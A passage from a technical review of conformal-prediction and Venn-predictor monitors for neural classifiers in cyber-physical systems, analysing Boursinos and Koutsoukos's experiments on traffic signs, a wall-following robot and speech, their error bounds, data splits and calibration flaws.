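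For some of the scores, the search effectively disables the monitor. Under the margin score, every label except the network's top answer has a positive score, and the only calibration examples with positive scores are those the network misclassified. Once ε reaches the network's error rate on the calibration set, only the top label can enter a set, and it almost always does. The monitor then accepts almost every input and has the same error rate as the network. The same reasoning applies to the one-nearest-neighbour and centroid scores, except that the error rate is that of a classifier that picks the label with the lowest score.

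### Traffic signs and a robot beside a wall

For perception, Boursinos and Koutsoukos used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues compiled it from about ten hours of daytime video, which gave 51,840 cropped images of 43 types of sign (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). Boursinos and Koutsoukos used 26,640 images, resized to 32 × 32 pixels. Their network was MobileNet, a design for devices with little computing power, and it classified 96.5% of the test images correctly.

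For control, they used the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Wall-Following Robot Navigation Data* (2010). A SCITOS-G5 robot had circled one room four times while 24 ultrasound sensors around its waist took nine readings a second. The 5,456 readings cover about ten minutes, and each is labeled with one of four actions: move forward, slight left turn, slight right turn or sharp right turn. A network with a single hidden layer of 20 units chose the correct action for 86.8% of the test readings. The monitor ran only on recorded data and never affected the robot's movement.

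Boursinos and Koutsoukos kept 10% of each dataset for testing and split the rest into 80% for training and 20% for calibration and validation. This left about 4,796 calibration and 2,664 test images for the signs, and about 982 calibration and 546 test readings for the robot. In the table below, "errors" are incorrect predictions, interpreted here as sets that miss the true label, and "multiple" means sets with several labels. The table omits the Brier results, which were within one percentage point of the margin results.

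| Data and score | ε found by search | Errors at that ε | Errors, ε = 0.01 | Multiple, ε = 0.01 | Errors, ε = 0.02 | Multiple, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, k-nearest neighbours | 0.021 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Signs, one nearest neighbour | 0.016 | 2.3% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Signs, centroid | 0.026 | 2.8% | 1.2% | 4.8% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Signs, margin | 0.034 | 3.4% | 0.9% | 7.1% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
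| Signs, k-nearest neighbours, raw pixels | 0.198 | 16.9% | 0% | 100% | 1.8% | 76.5% |
| Signs, centroid, raw pixels | 0.825 | 85.3% | 2.5% | 100% | 3.5% | 100% |
| Robot, k-nearest neighbours | 0.140 | 16.5% | 0.9% | 63.0% | 1.3% | 51.4% |
| Robot, one nearest neighbour | 0.092 | 10.4% | 1.8% | 43.6% | 2.7% | 33.5% |
| Robot, centroid | 0.367 | 35.5% | 0.9% | 93.9% | 1.0% | 93.4% |
| Robot, margin | 0.109 | 13.2% | 0.7% | 58.6% | 1.3% | 46.7% |
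| Robot, k-nearest neighbours, raw readings | 0.198 | 22.3% | 0.7% | 72.2% | 1.6% | 58.4% |
| Robot, one nearest neighbour, raw readings | 0.122 | 12.6% | 1.1% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 37.5% |

The embedding made the method usable on the signs. At ε = 0.01, the k-nearest-neighbour score gave multiple labels for every image when it compared raw pixels, but for only 3.5% of images when it compared embeddings. Raw pixels probably gave multiple labels every time because more than 1% of the calibration images had no neighbour with their own label among the nearest 15. In that case, even the worst possible score has a p-value above 0.01, so every set contains all 43 labels.

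In the margin rows, the monitor at ε = 0.01 let through errors on at most 0.9% of the sign images, whereas the network alone misclassified 3.5%. It raised alarms on 7.1% of the images, and roughly 4% of all images triggered an alarm even though the network had classified them correctly. A more accurate network would need fewer alarms. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011) report in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* that one entrant's network reached 98.97% accuracy on images of the same size, though on a different test set.

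The monitor would be impractical on the robot because, at ε = 0.01, the margin score raised needless alarms on about 46% of readings, or roughly four a second. Part of the difficulty is that the monitor judges each reading by itself. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, even a simple linear network can steer this robot when given past readings along with the current one, but it fails with the current reading alone.

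The search for ε had the effect expected from the formulas. With the margin score, it gave an ε of 0.109 for the robot, and the test error was 13.2%, the same as the network's error rate without a monitor.

### How often accepted outputs are wrong

The bound of ε does not cover the single-label sets on their own, where errors can be more frequent. For problems with two labels, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derived the rate that does apply to them:

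error rate among single-label sets = (ε − share of empty sets) / (share of single-label sets)

The equation is exact for a version of the method that breaks ties at random and receives each true label right after its prediction. With more than two possible labels, a set containing several labels can also miss the true one, so the equation gives only an upper limit. Engineers can estimate this limit by counting empty and single-label sets on unlabelled data from the road, provided those data are still exchangeable with the calibration set.

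The same arithmetic applies to the measured errors. With k-nearest neighbours and ε = 0.02, 1.3% of the robot's sets missed the true action and 51.4% contained several actions. If all the misses were among the other 48.6%, the error rate for those was about 2.7%. With the centroid score and ε = 0.01, only about 33 of the 546 test readings raised no alarm. Up to 5 of those were wrong, and 5 errors would be a rate of 15%, no better than the unmonitored network's. On the signs, alarms were rare, so the k-nearest-neighbour error rate rose only from 1.1% of all images to at most 1.14% of the accepted ones.

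Statisticians call this the problem of selective inference. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, coverage among selected cases may be far below the nominal rate. In a house-price example from *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023), intervals with 90% nominal coverage contained the true price for only 61.51% of the selected houses. A corrected method raised coverage to 91.43%. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) obtains a guarantee for selected cases by ranking them against a suitable subset of the calibration data. A monitor that applied this idea to its accepted outputs would need a larger calibration set, especially if it accepted as few outputs as the robot's monitor did.

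Another approach is to reduce the number of alarms, which narrows the gap between the two error rates. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) introduces a score meant to produce more single-label sets while keeping the average set small. It reports that the score balances these aims better than existing methods, but its bound still holds only on average over all inputs.

### Why the empty set seldom signals an unfamiliar input

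Under the margin score, the network's top label always has a negative score, and every misclassified calibration image has a positive one. The top label's p-value is therefore at least the share of misclassified calibration images, which was about 3.4% for the signs, so no image can produce an empty set at ε = 0.01 or 0.02, even if it doesn't show a sign. An unfamiliar image can still cause an alarm if the network splits its probability between labels, but networks often do not.

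The centroid score has the same limitation at both settings, and the one-nearest-neighbour score has it at ε = 0.01. The k-nearest-neighbour score can give an empty set when the neighbours have many different labels. Boursinos and Koutsoukos did not test any of the scores on unfamiliar inputs in this work, so their interpretation of the empty set remained a conjecture.

### How much the calibration data can support

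Boursinos and Koutsoukos plot results for error rates as low as 0.1%. With about 4,796 calibration images, the threshold at that level depends on the five largest scores. By Vovk's formula for a single calibration set, there is about a one in twenty chance that the long-run error rate is above 0.19%, nearly double the target. The test set was too small to detect this, since 2,664 images would contain only two or three errors at the target rate. At a target of 1%, the threshold depends on the 48 largest scores, and there is the same chance that the long-run error rate is above 1.25%.

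Searching for ε weakens the guarantee further, because the proof requires a value fixed without looking at the data. Boursinos and Koutsoukos appear to have searched for ε on the same examples they used for calibration. Counting the Brier and temperature-scaled scores, the test error exceeded the ε found by search in 11 of 14 embedding results. With ε fixed at 0.01 or 0.02, the test error exceeded it in 7 of 28. These results are far from independent because they share data and networks, but the difference is in the expected direction.

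Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, offer two remedies. Engineers can choose ε on a third, separate part of the data, which leaves less for training and calibration, or they can use a bound that holds for every ε at once. The simplest such bound adds √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) to the claimed error rate, where n is the number of calibration examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 4,796 images and δ = 0.05, this adds two percentage points. The error rate claimed for the k-nearest-neighbour monitor would then rise from 2.1% to 4.1%, which is worse than the 3.5% measured for the network alone.

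The images also vary less than one would expect from their number, because Stallkamp and colleagues included 30 pictures of each physical sign, taken as the car drove past it. When they divided the benchmark, they kept all pictures of a sign in the same part, because the parts would otherwise not be independent. Boursinos and Koutsoukos give only the percentages of their split and don't say whether they kept pictures of the same sign together.

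If the images were split at random, a typical test image had about 20 pictures of the same sign in the training set. The test would then measure how the monitor handles new pictures of signs already in the training set, although a car mostly encounters new signs. This might also explain why the k-nearest-neighbour score, with 2.3% errors and no prediction sets containing multiple labels, did better than the network that produced the embeddings. If each sign's pictures were kept together, the 4,796 calibration images come from only about 160 signs, far too few to support a claim about an error rate of one in a thousand.

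One result suggests that the pictures of each sign were kept together. At ε = 0.01, the centroid score on raw pixels missed the true label of about 67 test images, when 27 were expected. If the images were independent, chance would almost never produce such a gap, but two unusual signs with 30 pictures each could. Boursinos and Koutsoukos do not discuss this result.

The monitor can also meet its overall bound while getting every sign of one type wrong. The benchmark includes types with as few as nine physical signs, or 270 images, about 0.5% of the total. At ε = 0.01, the monitor could exclude the true label on all 270 images and still meet the bound.

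### Time, memory and the limits of borrowed features

Boursinos and Koutsoukos measured speed and memory on a desktop computer with a GeForce RTX 2080 graphics card. For the traffic signs they found:

| Score | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours, raw pixels | 81.1 ms | 836.2 MB |
| k-nearest neighbours, embeddings | 6.9 ms | 71.5 MB |
| One nearest neighbour, embeddings | 30 ms | 1.4 GB |
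| Centroid, raw pixels | 10.1 ms | 1.1 MB |
| Centroid, embeddings | 7.2 ms | 40.7 MB |
| Margin | 7.0 ms | 40.7 MB |

Most of the 40.7 MB is the network, which the car has to store anyway. The training embeddings and the search tree for finding neighbours quickly add about 31 MB. The one-nearest-neighbour score is more demanding because it needs a separate search for each of the 43 labels. On raw pixels, it needed so much memory that Boursinos and Koutsoukos reported no result. For the robot, all the scores took between 1 and 3.1 ms, and the embedding saved little because it only reduced 24 readings to 20 numbers.

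The camera that recorded the signs captured 25 frames a second, or one every 40 ms. A 7 ms check fits into that interval on a desktop, but a car's computer may be slower and a frame may contain several signs. The monitor also starts from an image already cropped to a single sign. The original frames measured 1360 × 1024 pixels, 1,360 times as many as the network received. In a car, another component would have to find the signs in those frames, and this monitor would not detect any signs that component missed.

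The robot's centroid results show a weakness in the embedding. From the same 20 numbers, the network's last layer chose the right action for 86.8% of readings, but picking the nearest centroid would have been wrong for more than a third of them. The embedding contained the information to tell the actions apart, but readings with the same action did not cluster tightly around their average. The network was trained to predict correct labels, with no direct requirement on distances. Boursinos and Koutsoukos proposed better representations as future work, and for their next monitors they trained networks to produce useful distances.

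## Learning distances between inputs, and the aim of reaching camera images (2020 to 2021)

A classifier can label inputs correctly without placing similar ones close together in its embedding space. Its last layer multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, which can be near zero for numbers unrelated to the label, but straight-line distance counts every number equally.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for stop signs and −1 for yield signs, and the second runs from −10 to 10 with the brightness of the image. The last layer gives brightness a weight of zero and classifies every sign correctly. But a dark stop sign at (1, −10) and a bright one at (1, 10) are 20 apart, while a stop sign at (1, 0) is 2 away from a yield sign at (−1, 0). The average stop-sign embedding therefore represents its class poorly, and an input's nearest neighbour may well have the wrong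 label.

Distance metric learning makes such embeddings less likely by training a network on the distances between inputs, so that inputs with the same label end up close together and those with different labels far apart. Boursinos and Koutsoukos tried two ways to do this.

### Triplets and pairs

A triplet network consists of three copies of one network with the same weights. Each training step uses an anchor (any training example), a positive with the same label and a negative with a different label. With d for the distance between two embeddings and a, p and n for the three examples, the loss is

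L = max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m, 0)

The margin m sets how much farther from the anchor the negative has to be than the positive. Suppose the anchor and the positive are left-turn signs 1.0 apart, the negative is a right-turn sign 1.2 from the anchor, and m is 0.5. The loss is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. The negative is farther away than the positive, but by less than the margin, so training adjusts the weights to widen the gap. If the negative moves to 1.6 and the positive stays at 1.0, the sum is −0.1, so the loss is zero and this triplet no longer affects the weights.

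About 19,000 sign images in 43 classes give more than a hundred billion possible triplets, and after some training a random one will usually have zero loss. *Trusted Confidence Bounds for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020) therefore describes a search for difficult cases, known as mining. For each anchor, the search picks the farthest example of the same class, then looks for "hard" negatives, which lie closer to the anchor than this positive does. A looser search also accepts "semi-hard" negatives, which lie farther away than the positive but by less than the margin. Mining risks repeatedly selecting a mislabelled image, because such an image is likely to be the farthest member of its supposed class.

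The second design, a siamese network, has two copies and learns from pairs. Its contrastive loss should equal d for a pair with the same label, which pulls the two together, and max(0, m − d) for a pair with different labels, which pushes them apart until they are m away from each other. In their 2021 journal paper, Boursinos and Koutsoukos write it as

L = y · d + (1 − y) · max(0, m − d)

and define y as 0 for a pair with the same label and 1 for a pair with different labels. That definition is backwards. With m = 1, two stop signs at a distance of 0.2 would have a loss of 0.8, which training could remove only by moving them apart. A stop sign and a yield sign at a distance of 3 would have a loss of 3, which would shrink as they moved together. Swapping the two values of y repairs the formula, and the explanation that follows it in the paper fits the repaired version. The experiments must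 have used the correct form too, since the trained networks did group inputs by class.

### The robot beside the wall, March 2020

*Trusted Confidence Bounds* tested the triplet network on recorded ultrasound readings from the wall-following robot. The base network had three layers of 128 units and a fourth of 16 units, which supplied the embedding. Boursinos and Koutsoukos trained it once as a classifier and once in a triplet, so the two versions differed only in their training.

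They measured how well the classes separated with the silhouette. For each reading, this compares A, the average distance to other readings of the same class, with B, the average distance to the nearest other class:

silhouette = (B − A) / max(A, B)

A reading with A = 1 and B = 4 has a silhouette of 0.75. Values near zero mean the classes overlap, and a negative value means the reading lies closer to another class than to its own. On validation data, the average silhouette was 0.46 for the triplet embedding and 0.17 for the classifier's embedding.

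Accuracy also rose, though the evidence for this is weaker. A vote among the 15 nearest triplet embeddings chose the right action for 91.2% of test readings, against 88.5% for the ordinary classifier, a difference of 15 readings out of about 546. The comparison also changes both the embedding and the rule for choosing a label. When the monitor applied the same k-nearest-neighbour score to both embeddings, its errors at the ε found by search differed by only about five readings.

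The clearest gain was for the nearest-centroid score. As before, "multiple" means prediction sets with several labels:

| Score and embedding | ε found by search | Errors at that ε | Multiple, ε = 0.01 | Multiple, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours, classifier | 0.095 | 10.2% | 100% | 39.7% |
| k-nearest neighbours, triplet | 0.089 | 9.3% | 100% | 11.9% |
| One nearest neighbour, classifier | 0.080 | 7.9% | 33.9% | 22.2% |
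| One nearest neighbour, triplet | 0.087 | 6.8% | 44.3% | 13.2% |
| Centroid, classifier | 0.201 | 19.4% | 75.3% | 69.0% |
| Centroid, triplet | 0.092 | 8.8% | 50.4% | 9.0% |

With the triplet embedding, the smallest ε that removed all sets with several labels fell from 0.201 to 0.092 for the centroid score. At ε = 0.05, every score raised far fewer alarms than before. At the stricter ε = 0.01, the one-nearest-neighbour score raised more alarms than before, and the k-nearest-neighbour score still raised one for every reading.

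None of these settings would suit a working robot. The best result at ε = 0.05 had alarms on 9% of readings and errors on 5.8%. At nine readings a second, that is nearly one alarm a second and a wrong or missing action about every two seconds.

The January monitor had already handled small images of traffic signs, but only with classifier features. The triplet version had been tested on inputs no larger than 24 ultrasound readings. Boursinos and Koutsoukos ended the March paper by aiming to scale this version to "images, like the camera outputs on self driving vehicles." They also suggested combining several scores by voting on the labels in each set, to make the sets smaller.

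### Speakers and larger traffic signs, 2021

In the journal paper, Boursinos and Koutsoukos pursued that aim with 26,640 traffic-sign images, each resized to 96 × 96 pixels, nine times as many pixels as in the first monitor. A modified version of VGG16, a standard image classifier, turned each image into 128 numbers. They also repeated the robot test with an embedding of only eight numbers and added a speech task, in which a network had to recognise which of five political leaders was talking in each of 7,501 one-second clips. They mixed in noises such as a dishwasher or a running tap at half the volume of the speech, then converted each clip to 8,000 frequency components, which the network reduced to 32 numbers.

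Both kinds of distance learning separated the classes better than ordinary training did. On validation images of signs, the average silhouette was −0.23 for raw pixels, 0.24 for classifier features, 0.43 for the triplet network and 0.72 for the siamese network. The siamese network also did best on the other two tasks. Its advantage probably comes from the contrastive loss, which keeps pulling two stop signs together until they coincide, whereas the triplet loss stops once the margin is met.

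For example, given a 60 km/h sign, the monitor using the siamese network and the centroid score returned the speed limits 50, 60 and 80 for ε from 0.001 to just under 0.004. It returned 50 and 60 for ε from 0.004 to just under 0.006, and only 60 above that. A person would expect these signs to be confused, and a planner that received all three limits could drive at the lowest.

Better clusters did not always make a better monitor. The next table gives the smallest ε that removed all sets with several labels, so lower is better:

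| Data and score | Classifier features | Triplet | Siamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, k-nearest neighbours | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.066 |
| Robot, one nearest neighbour | 0.074 | None found | 0.078 |
| Robot, centroid | 0.133 | 0.095 | 0.062 |
| Speakers, k-nearest neighbours | 0.030 | 0.058 | 0.041 |
| Speakers, one nearest neighbour | 0.033 | 0.063 | 0.045 |
| Speakers, centroid | 0.141 | 0.058 | 0.043 |
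| Signs, k-nearest neighbours | 0.011 | 0.040 | 0.031 |
| Signs, one nearest neighbour | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| Signs, centroid | 0.182 | 0.067 | 0.038 |

Distance learning improved the centroid score on all three tasks. On the signs, the siamese network lowered its ε from 0.182 to 0.038, and at a fixed ε of 0.01 it cut the share of images with several labels from 71.8% to 8.7%. But the neighbour scores did better on signs and speakers with ordinary classifier features. On the signs they needed an ε of only 0.011 and 0.003, and at ε = 0.01 they gave several labels for 0.1% and 0% of images. Boursinos and Koutsoukos conclude that centroids work as well as the more resource-intensive scores "without any loss in performance". Their sign results support this only for comparisons within the siamese embedding, because the centroid monitor needed an ε more than ten times as high as the best neighbour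 score did on classifier features.

The 0.003 may be too good. The journal paper, like the January one, doesn't say whether the split kept pictures of the same physical sign together. If it didn't, the nearest neighbour may be another picture of the same sign, and classifier features could match the two by details such as a scratch or a shadow. Siamese training tends to remove such details because it pulls all signs of a type together. The ranking could therefore change on signs the network has never seen.

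The one-nearest-neighbour monitor also produced empty sets for ordinary signs at ε = 0.01, where it missed the true label on 1% of test images. Raising ε can only remove labels from a set, and at ε = 0.003 at most 0.3% of the sets contained only a wrong label. At least 0.7% of the images must therefore have had an empty set at ε = 0.01. A car that treated empty sets as a sign of unfamiliar conditions would have raised a false alarm on each of these images.

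Tight clusters cause a different problem for the k-nearest-neighbour score. On the robot data at ε = 0.02, the monitor gave several labels with this score for 36.3% of readings when it used classifier features, and for every reading when it used the siamese or triplet embedding. A difficult reading may have 12 neighbours of the wrong class out of 20 in a loose embedding, but in a tight one it tends to land deep inside the wrong cluster, where all 20 are wrong. The score then loses the intermediate values that would have ranked readings by difficulty. Once more than 2% of calibration readings have the worst possible score, the monitor cannot exclude any label at ε = 0.02.

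The missing entry in the table is for the triplet embedding with the one-nearest-neighbour score, where 38.6% of the robot's test readings had several labels even at ε = 1. The formula shouldn't allow this, because only the class nearest to a reading can have a ratio below 1. The paper doesn't explain the failure. One possible cause is that the network placed readings of different classes on exactly the same point, which would make the score zero divided by zero.

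### Errors above the chosen rate

The journal paper concludes that error rates were well calibrated "in all configurations", but several of its measured rates exceed ε. At ε = 0.01, the monitor missed the true label on 1.5% of test inputs in two of the speech results and two of the sign results. Chance can produce such an excess in two ways, because both the test set and the calibration set are finite. With n calibration and t test examples, the standard deviation of the measured error rate is approximately

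√(ε(1 − ε) × (1/n + 1/t))

For the speakers, n is about 1,350 and t about 750, so the standard deviation is 0.45 percentage points. An error rate of 1.5% means 11 errors where 7.5 were expected, which is about one standard deviation too many and not unusual. The signs had about 4,795 calibration and 2,664 test images, so the standard deviation is 0.24 points, and 1.5% means 40 errors instead of 27. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 35 tests, which is borderline in a table with dozens of results.

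The pattern across the table is harder to dismiss. On speakers and signs, the triplet network's error rate exceeded ε in all 12 results at the two fixed settings, reaching 2.1% at ε = 0.01. With classifier features or the siamese network, the error rate exceeded ε in 7 of 24 results. The 12 triplet results come from two trained networks and share their data, so they are closer to two independent observations than to 12.

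Calibration data leaking into training could also produce this pattern. Boursinos and Koutsoukos describe the held-out 20% as being for "calibration and/or validation", and for the speech and sign tasks they chose the mining rule that gave the better results. If they compared the rules on the calibration examples, the calibration scores would be too low and the error rate on new inputs would exceed ε. They don't report which data they used for the comparison.

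### Time and memory

Storing one average per class takes very little space. For 43 signs with 128 numbers each, the centroids occupy about 22 kilobytes. On the same desktop computer as before, the siamese monitor needed:

| Signs, score | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.6 ms | 38.4 MB |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.5 ms | 70.1 MB |
| One nearest neighbour | 21.8 ms | 1.4 GB |
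| k-nearest neighbours, raw pixels | 654 ms | 8.9 GB |

Nearly all of the 38.4 MB is the network. The raw-pixel search took more than half a second per image, which is too slow to use in traffic, so some embedding is essential at this image size. The choice of embedding hardly affects the computing resources needed, because the classifier features have the same length. An engineer with 32 MB to spare could use k-nearest neighbours on classifier features, in the same 0.6 ms, and get the lower ε of 0.011.

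The January monitor took about 7 ms per image, with a lighter network and smaller images. Boursinos and Koutsoukos report average times over the whole test set and do not explain the improvement. Processing images in batches lowers the average time per image but not the wait for a single image, so the monitor might be slower in a car.

### Probability intervals instead of prediction sets

A planner may find a probability easier to use than a set of labels. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Reliable Probability Intervals For Classification Using Inductive Venn Predictors*, used learned distances to compute a lower and an upper probability for each label. Venn predictors are related to conformal prediction and, like it, originally required retraining the model for every new input. *Inductive Venn Prediction* removed this requirement by separating training from calibration, and found that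 the faster version also gave narrower intervals.

The method sorts the calibration examples into categories by a fixed rule, called a taxonomy. One simple rule is to group images by their nearest centroid. When a new image arrives, the method finds its category and counts the true labels there. If the category holds N calibration examples and k of them have label y, the probability of y lies between

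k / (N + 1) and (k + 1) / (N + 1)

The lower value supposes that the new image has some other label, and the upper value that it has label y.

Suppose 99 calibration images lie nearest to the 60 km/h centroid, and 96 of them really show 60 while 3 show 80. A new image in this category gets a probability of 0.96 to 0.97 for 60, 0.03 to 0.04 for 80, and 0 to 0.01 for every other sign. The system outputs "60 km/h" with an error probability of 3% to 4%.

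Vovk and Petej (2014) prove in *Venn-Abers Predictors* that for a question with two answers, such as whether a sign shows 60, one of the two values is always perfectly calibrated if the examples are independent draws from one distribution. The reasoning resembles that for conformal prediction. Once the new image has joined its category with its true label, it is equally likely to be any of the N + 1 images there, so the chance that it shows 60 equals the share of them that do. That share is either the lower or the upper value, and nobody can tell which before learning the label, but with 99 earlier images in the category the two differ by only 0.01.

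Calibration alone is easy to get. Vovk and Petej point out that a predictor can ignore the input, put every example into a single category, and still satisfy the theorem. For every image, it would give the overall frequency of 60 km/h signs. The interval's usefulness depends on the taxonomy, just as a prediction set's usefulness depends on the nonconformity score.

Grouping by nearest centroid has an advantage over the prediction sets because its interval describes how often the answer "60 km/h" is right when the system gives it, whereas the conformal bound averages over all inputs, including those that raise an alarm. However, every image nearest to the 60 km/h centroid gets the same interval, whether the image is sharp or badly blurred. With 43 centroids there are only 43 possible intervals, so this monitor can flag a type of answer as unreliable but not an individual image.

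Boursinos and Koutsoukos therefore also tried rules that divide the categories further. One splits each category by whether the image lies within a chosen distance of its centroid, and another by how many of the image's nearest neighbours disagree with the majority. Smaller categories give wider intervals. For the lower bound of an interval to reach 0.99, a category needs at least 99 calibration examples, all with the right label. A category with no examples gives every label an interval from 0 to 1.

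They compared these rules with four that sort images by softmax probabilities, which Papadopoulos, in *Reliable Probabilistic Classification with Neural Networks* (2013, posted online in 2023), had proposed. The tests covered the traffic signs, photographs of 131 kinds of fruit and vegetables, and the network traffic of an internet-connected thermostat, which was either normal or under one of ten attacks by botnets (networks of hijacked devices). The table gives silhouettes and the accuracy of the predicted label, with the simple one-category-per-class rules in the last two columns:

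| Data | Silhouette, classifier | Silhouette, siamese | Accuracy, best softmax rule | Accuracy, nearest neighbours | Accuracy, centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 0.56 | 0.98 | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Fruit | 0.52 | 0.85 | 98.6% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Thermostat | 0.27 | 0.46 | 83.0% | 93.5% | 79.4% |

In the thermostat results, the siamese network separated the attacks only moderately, so a single average described each attack badly and the centroid rule did worse than softmax. The neighbour rule gained more than ten points on the same embedding but needed 43.8 MB of memory instead of 24 KB.

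The probabilities closely matched the observed accuracy in all three tests. On the signs, the expected calibration error was 0.4% for the simple distance rules and 0.5% for the simplest softmax rule, a negligible difference. When Boursinos and Koutsoukos split each sign category by distance to the centroid, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin rose from 0.4% to 50%. An empty category would explain the 50% gap, because its probability interval would run from 0 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.5 even if the answer is right.

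The average interval widths printed in the paper cannot be correct. The width given for the simple rules on signs is about 0.0000033, but with 43 categories and some 4,795 calibration images it should be about 43/4,795, or 0.009. Dividing 0.009 by the 2,664 test images gives almost exactly the printed number, so the paper probably divides by the test set size twice. This reasoning assumes that the benchmark was the same size as in the journal paper. An interval about one percentage point wide is still narrow enough to be useful.

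The sign results also differ widely between the two 2021 papers. Both trained siamese networks on 96 × 96 images from the same benchmark, but one reached a silhouette of 0.72 with a centroid error of 3.8%, and the other reached 0.98 with an error of 0.2%. The journal paper used VGG16 as its base network, and this one used MobileNet. Neither paper repeats its training from other random starting points, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference between methods comes from the methods themselves.

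Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2023) continued this line of work in *Efficient probability intervals for classification using inductive venn predictors*. Boursinos's dissertation, *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Learning Enabled Components*, describes an adaptive version that improves the intervals during operation by labeling new inputs itself. These labels can be wrong, but the calibration theorem assumes correct labels.

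### Cropped signs rather than road scenes

By the end of 2021 the monitor could assess a cropped image of one traffic sign in well under the time between two camera frames. This met only part of the aim stated in March 2020. The training method needs one label per image, but a full frame may contain several signs or none, and no single label describes a street with two cars, a cyclist and a traffic light.

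Every test image also belonged to one of the 43 types in the training set. Boursinos and Koutsoukos repeat that an empty set may indicate an out-of-distribution input, but again they did not test this. Distance learning does not guarantee an empty set for an unknown sign, because its losses only arrange the classes in the training data, and a network could place the sign in the middle of a known cluster.

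The original crops measured from 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 pixels. Enlarging the smallest ones to 96 × 96 adds pixels but no detail, so the larger input size overstates how much information the network receives about distant signs.

Boursinos and Koutsoukos acknowledge that their method is limited when some classes have few examples, because neither network may learn to cluster those classes well, which makes the scores worse. Drawing training pairs at random increases the imbalance, since a sign type with an eighth as many images as another supplies only a sixty-fourth as many same-label pairs. Boursinos and Koutsoukos also report that triplet training depends on finding good triplets, and that faster ways to find them were still being researched. They leave open how a vehicle should use a set that contains more than one label, and their design still calls a human in that case.

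## Consecutive frames and changing conditions, where the error bound fails (2020 to 2026)

Driving breaks exchangeability in two ways. A camera that passes a road sign records many frames of it, each much like the one before. Over a longer period, night falls, fog comes in or the car crosses a border, and the images become less like those in the calibration set.

Consecutive frames and drift affect the bound differently. If engineers calibrate a monitor on one picture of each of many signs, the bound still holds for a single frame of a new sign from the same population, taken at a comparable distance. But errors on consecutive frames cluster. At ε = 0.05, the monitor could be wrong on every frame of one sign in twenty and right on every frame of the other nineteen. Drift is worse because it raises the average error rate.

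### Shuffled frames and unseen signs

In *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2021, first published in 2020), Boursinos and Koutsoukos measured how their monitor handles sequences. The German traffic-sign benchmark contains 30-frame sequences, each showing one physical sign. They set aside a tenth of the sequences as one test set and a random tenth of the individual frames as another. They shuffled the remaining frames and used 80% for training and 20% for calibration and validation.

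The monitor used a triplet network on 96 × 96 images with the k-nearest-neighbor score. A search on the validation data gave ε = 0.017 as the smallest value that left no set with several labels. The results were:

| Test data | Accuracy of a nearest-neighbor vote | Sets that missed the true label | Sets with several labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled frames | 98.6% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Unseen sequences | 94.8% | 5.6% | 0% |

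On unseen signs, the error rate was more than three times the chosen ε. The monitor also did not signal greater uncertainty, since it produced no sets with multiple labels on either test.

Boursinos and Koutsoukos attribute the gap to the dependence between frames. Their random data split suggests a more specific cause, which is that the network trained on near-copies of the calibration images. For a calibration frame from a 30-frame sequence, the other 29 frames show the same sign, and the split puts about 21 of them in the training set. The calibration images therefore get unusually low nonconformity scores. The shuffled test frames also have near-copies in the training set, so the bound appears to hold for them. A sign that the car has never passed has none, so the threshold is too low for it.

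If this is the main cause, engineers can fix much of the problem by keeping all frames of a sign in the same part of the data. The threshold would rise, and the monitor would raise more alarms, but its error rate on new signs should come closer to ε.

The 5.6% error rate is a rough estimate. If the sequences came from the 26,640 images used in the other papers, the test contained only about 89 signs, and misreading five of them in every frame would account for all the errors. If errors clustered this way and the true rate were 1.7%, five or more signs would be misread by chance in about one test in fifty. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the true rate on new signs could be several percentage points higher or lower than 5.6%.

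### Waiting for frames to agree

Errors were more common in the early frames of a sequence, when the sign was far away and covered few pixels. Boursinos and Koutsoukos used this pattern in a feedback loop between the monitor and the camera. The monitor computes a prediction set for the current frame. If the set doesn't contain exactly one label, the monitor requests another frame. It passes a label to the decision-making software only after the prediction sets for k consecutive frames have each contained that label alone.

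They tried k = 1, 3 and 5. A larger k lowered the error rate for most values of ε, but decisions took longer. Below ε = 0.003, the monitor never reached a decision, probably because at least 0.3% of the calibration images had the worst possible score, the same problem as in the robot tests. The monitor needed 74.4 MB of memory. Each check took about 1 ms, so nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the camera. At 25 frames a second, five frames take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2.8 meters. That delay is acceptable if it means reading a speed limit correctly, though it could matter when the car has to detect a pedestrian.

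The loop helps less when errors cluster in consecutive frames. If each frame had an independent 5.6% chance of error, three consecutive errors would occur about once in 5,700 attempts. If the network misread certain signs in every frame and never misread the others, waiting would not help. Real signs fall between these two cases, because more pixels make a distant sign easier to read, but a sticker on a sign can mislead the network in every frame. Boursinos and Koutsoukos accept that the loop lowers the error rate without restoring a bound on it.

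*Conformal predictors for online track classification* (Pekala, Wang and Llorens, 2014) had already avoided counting frames by treating the whole sequence as one example. It combined conformal prediction with sequential hypothesis testing, which collects measurements until the evidence for one answer is strong enough. The method classifies an object from its full track of measurements and guarantees an error rate even when some tracks are unlike anything in the model. When no such tracks occur, it performs as well as the sequential test alone.

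### Merging p-values over several frames

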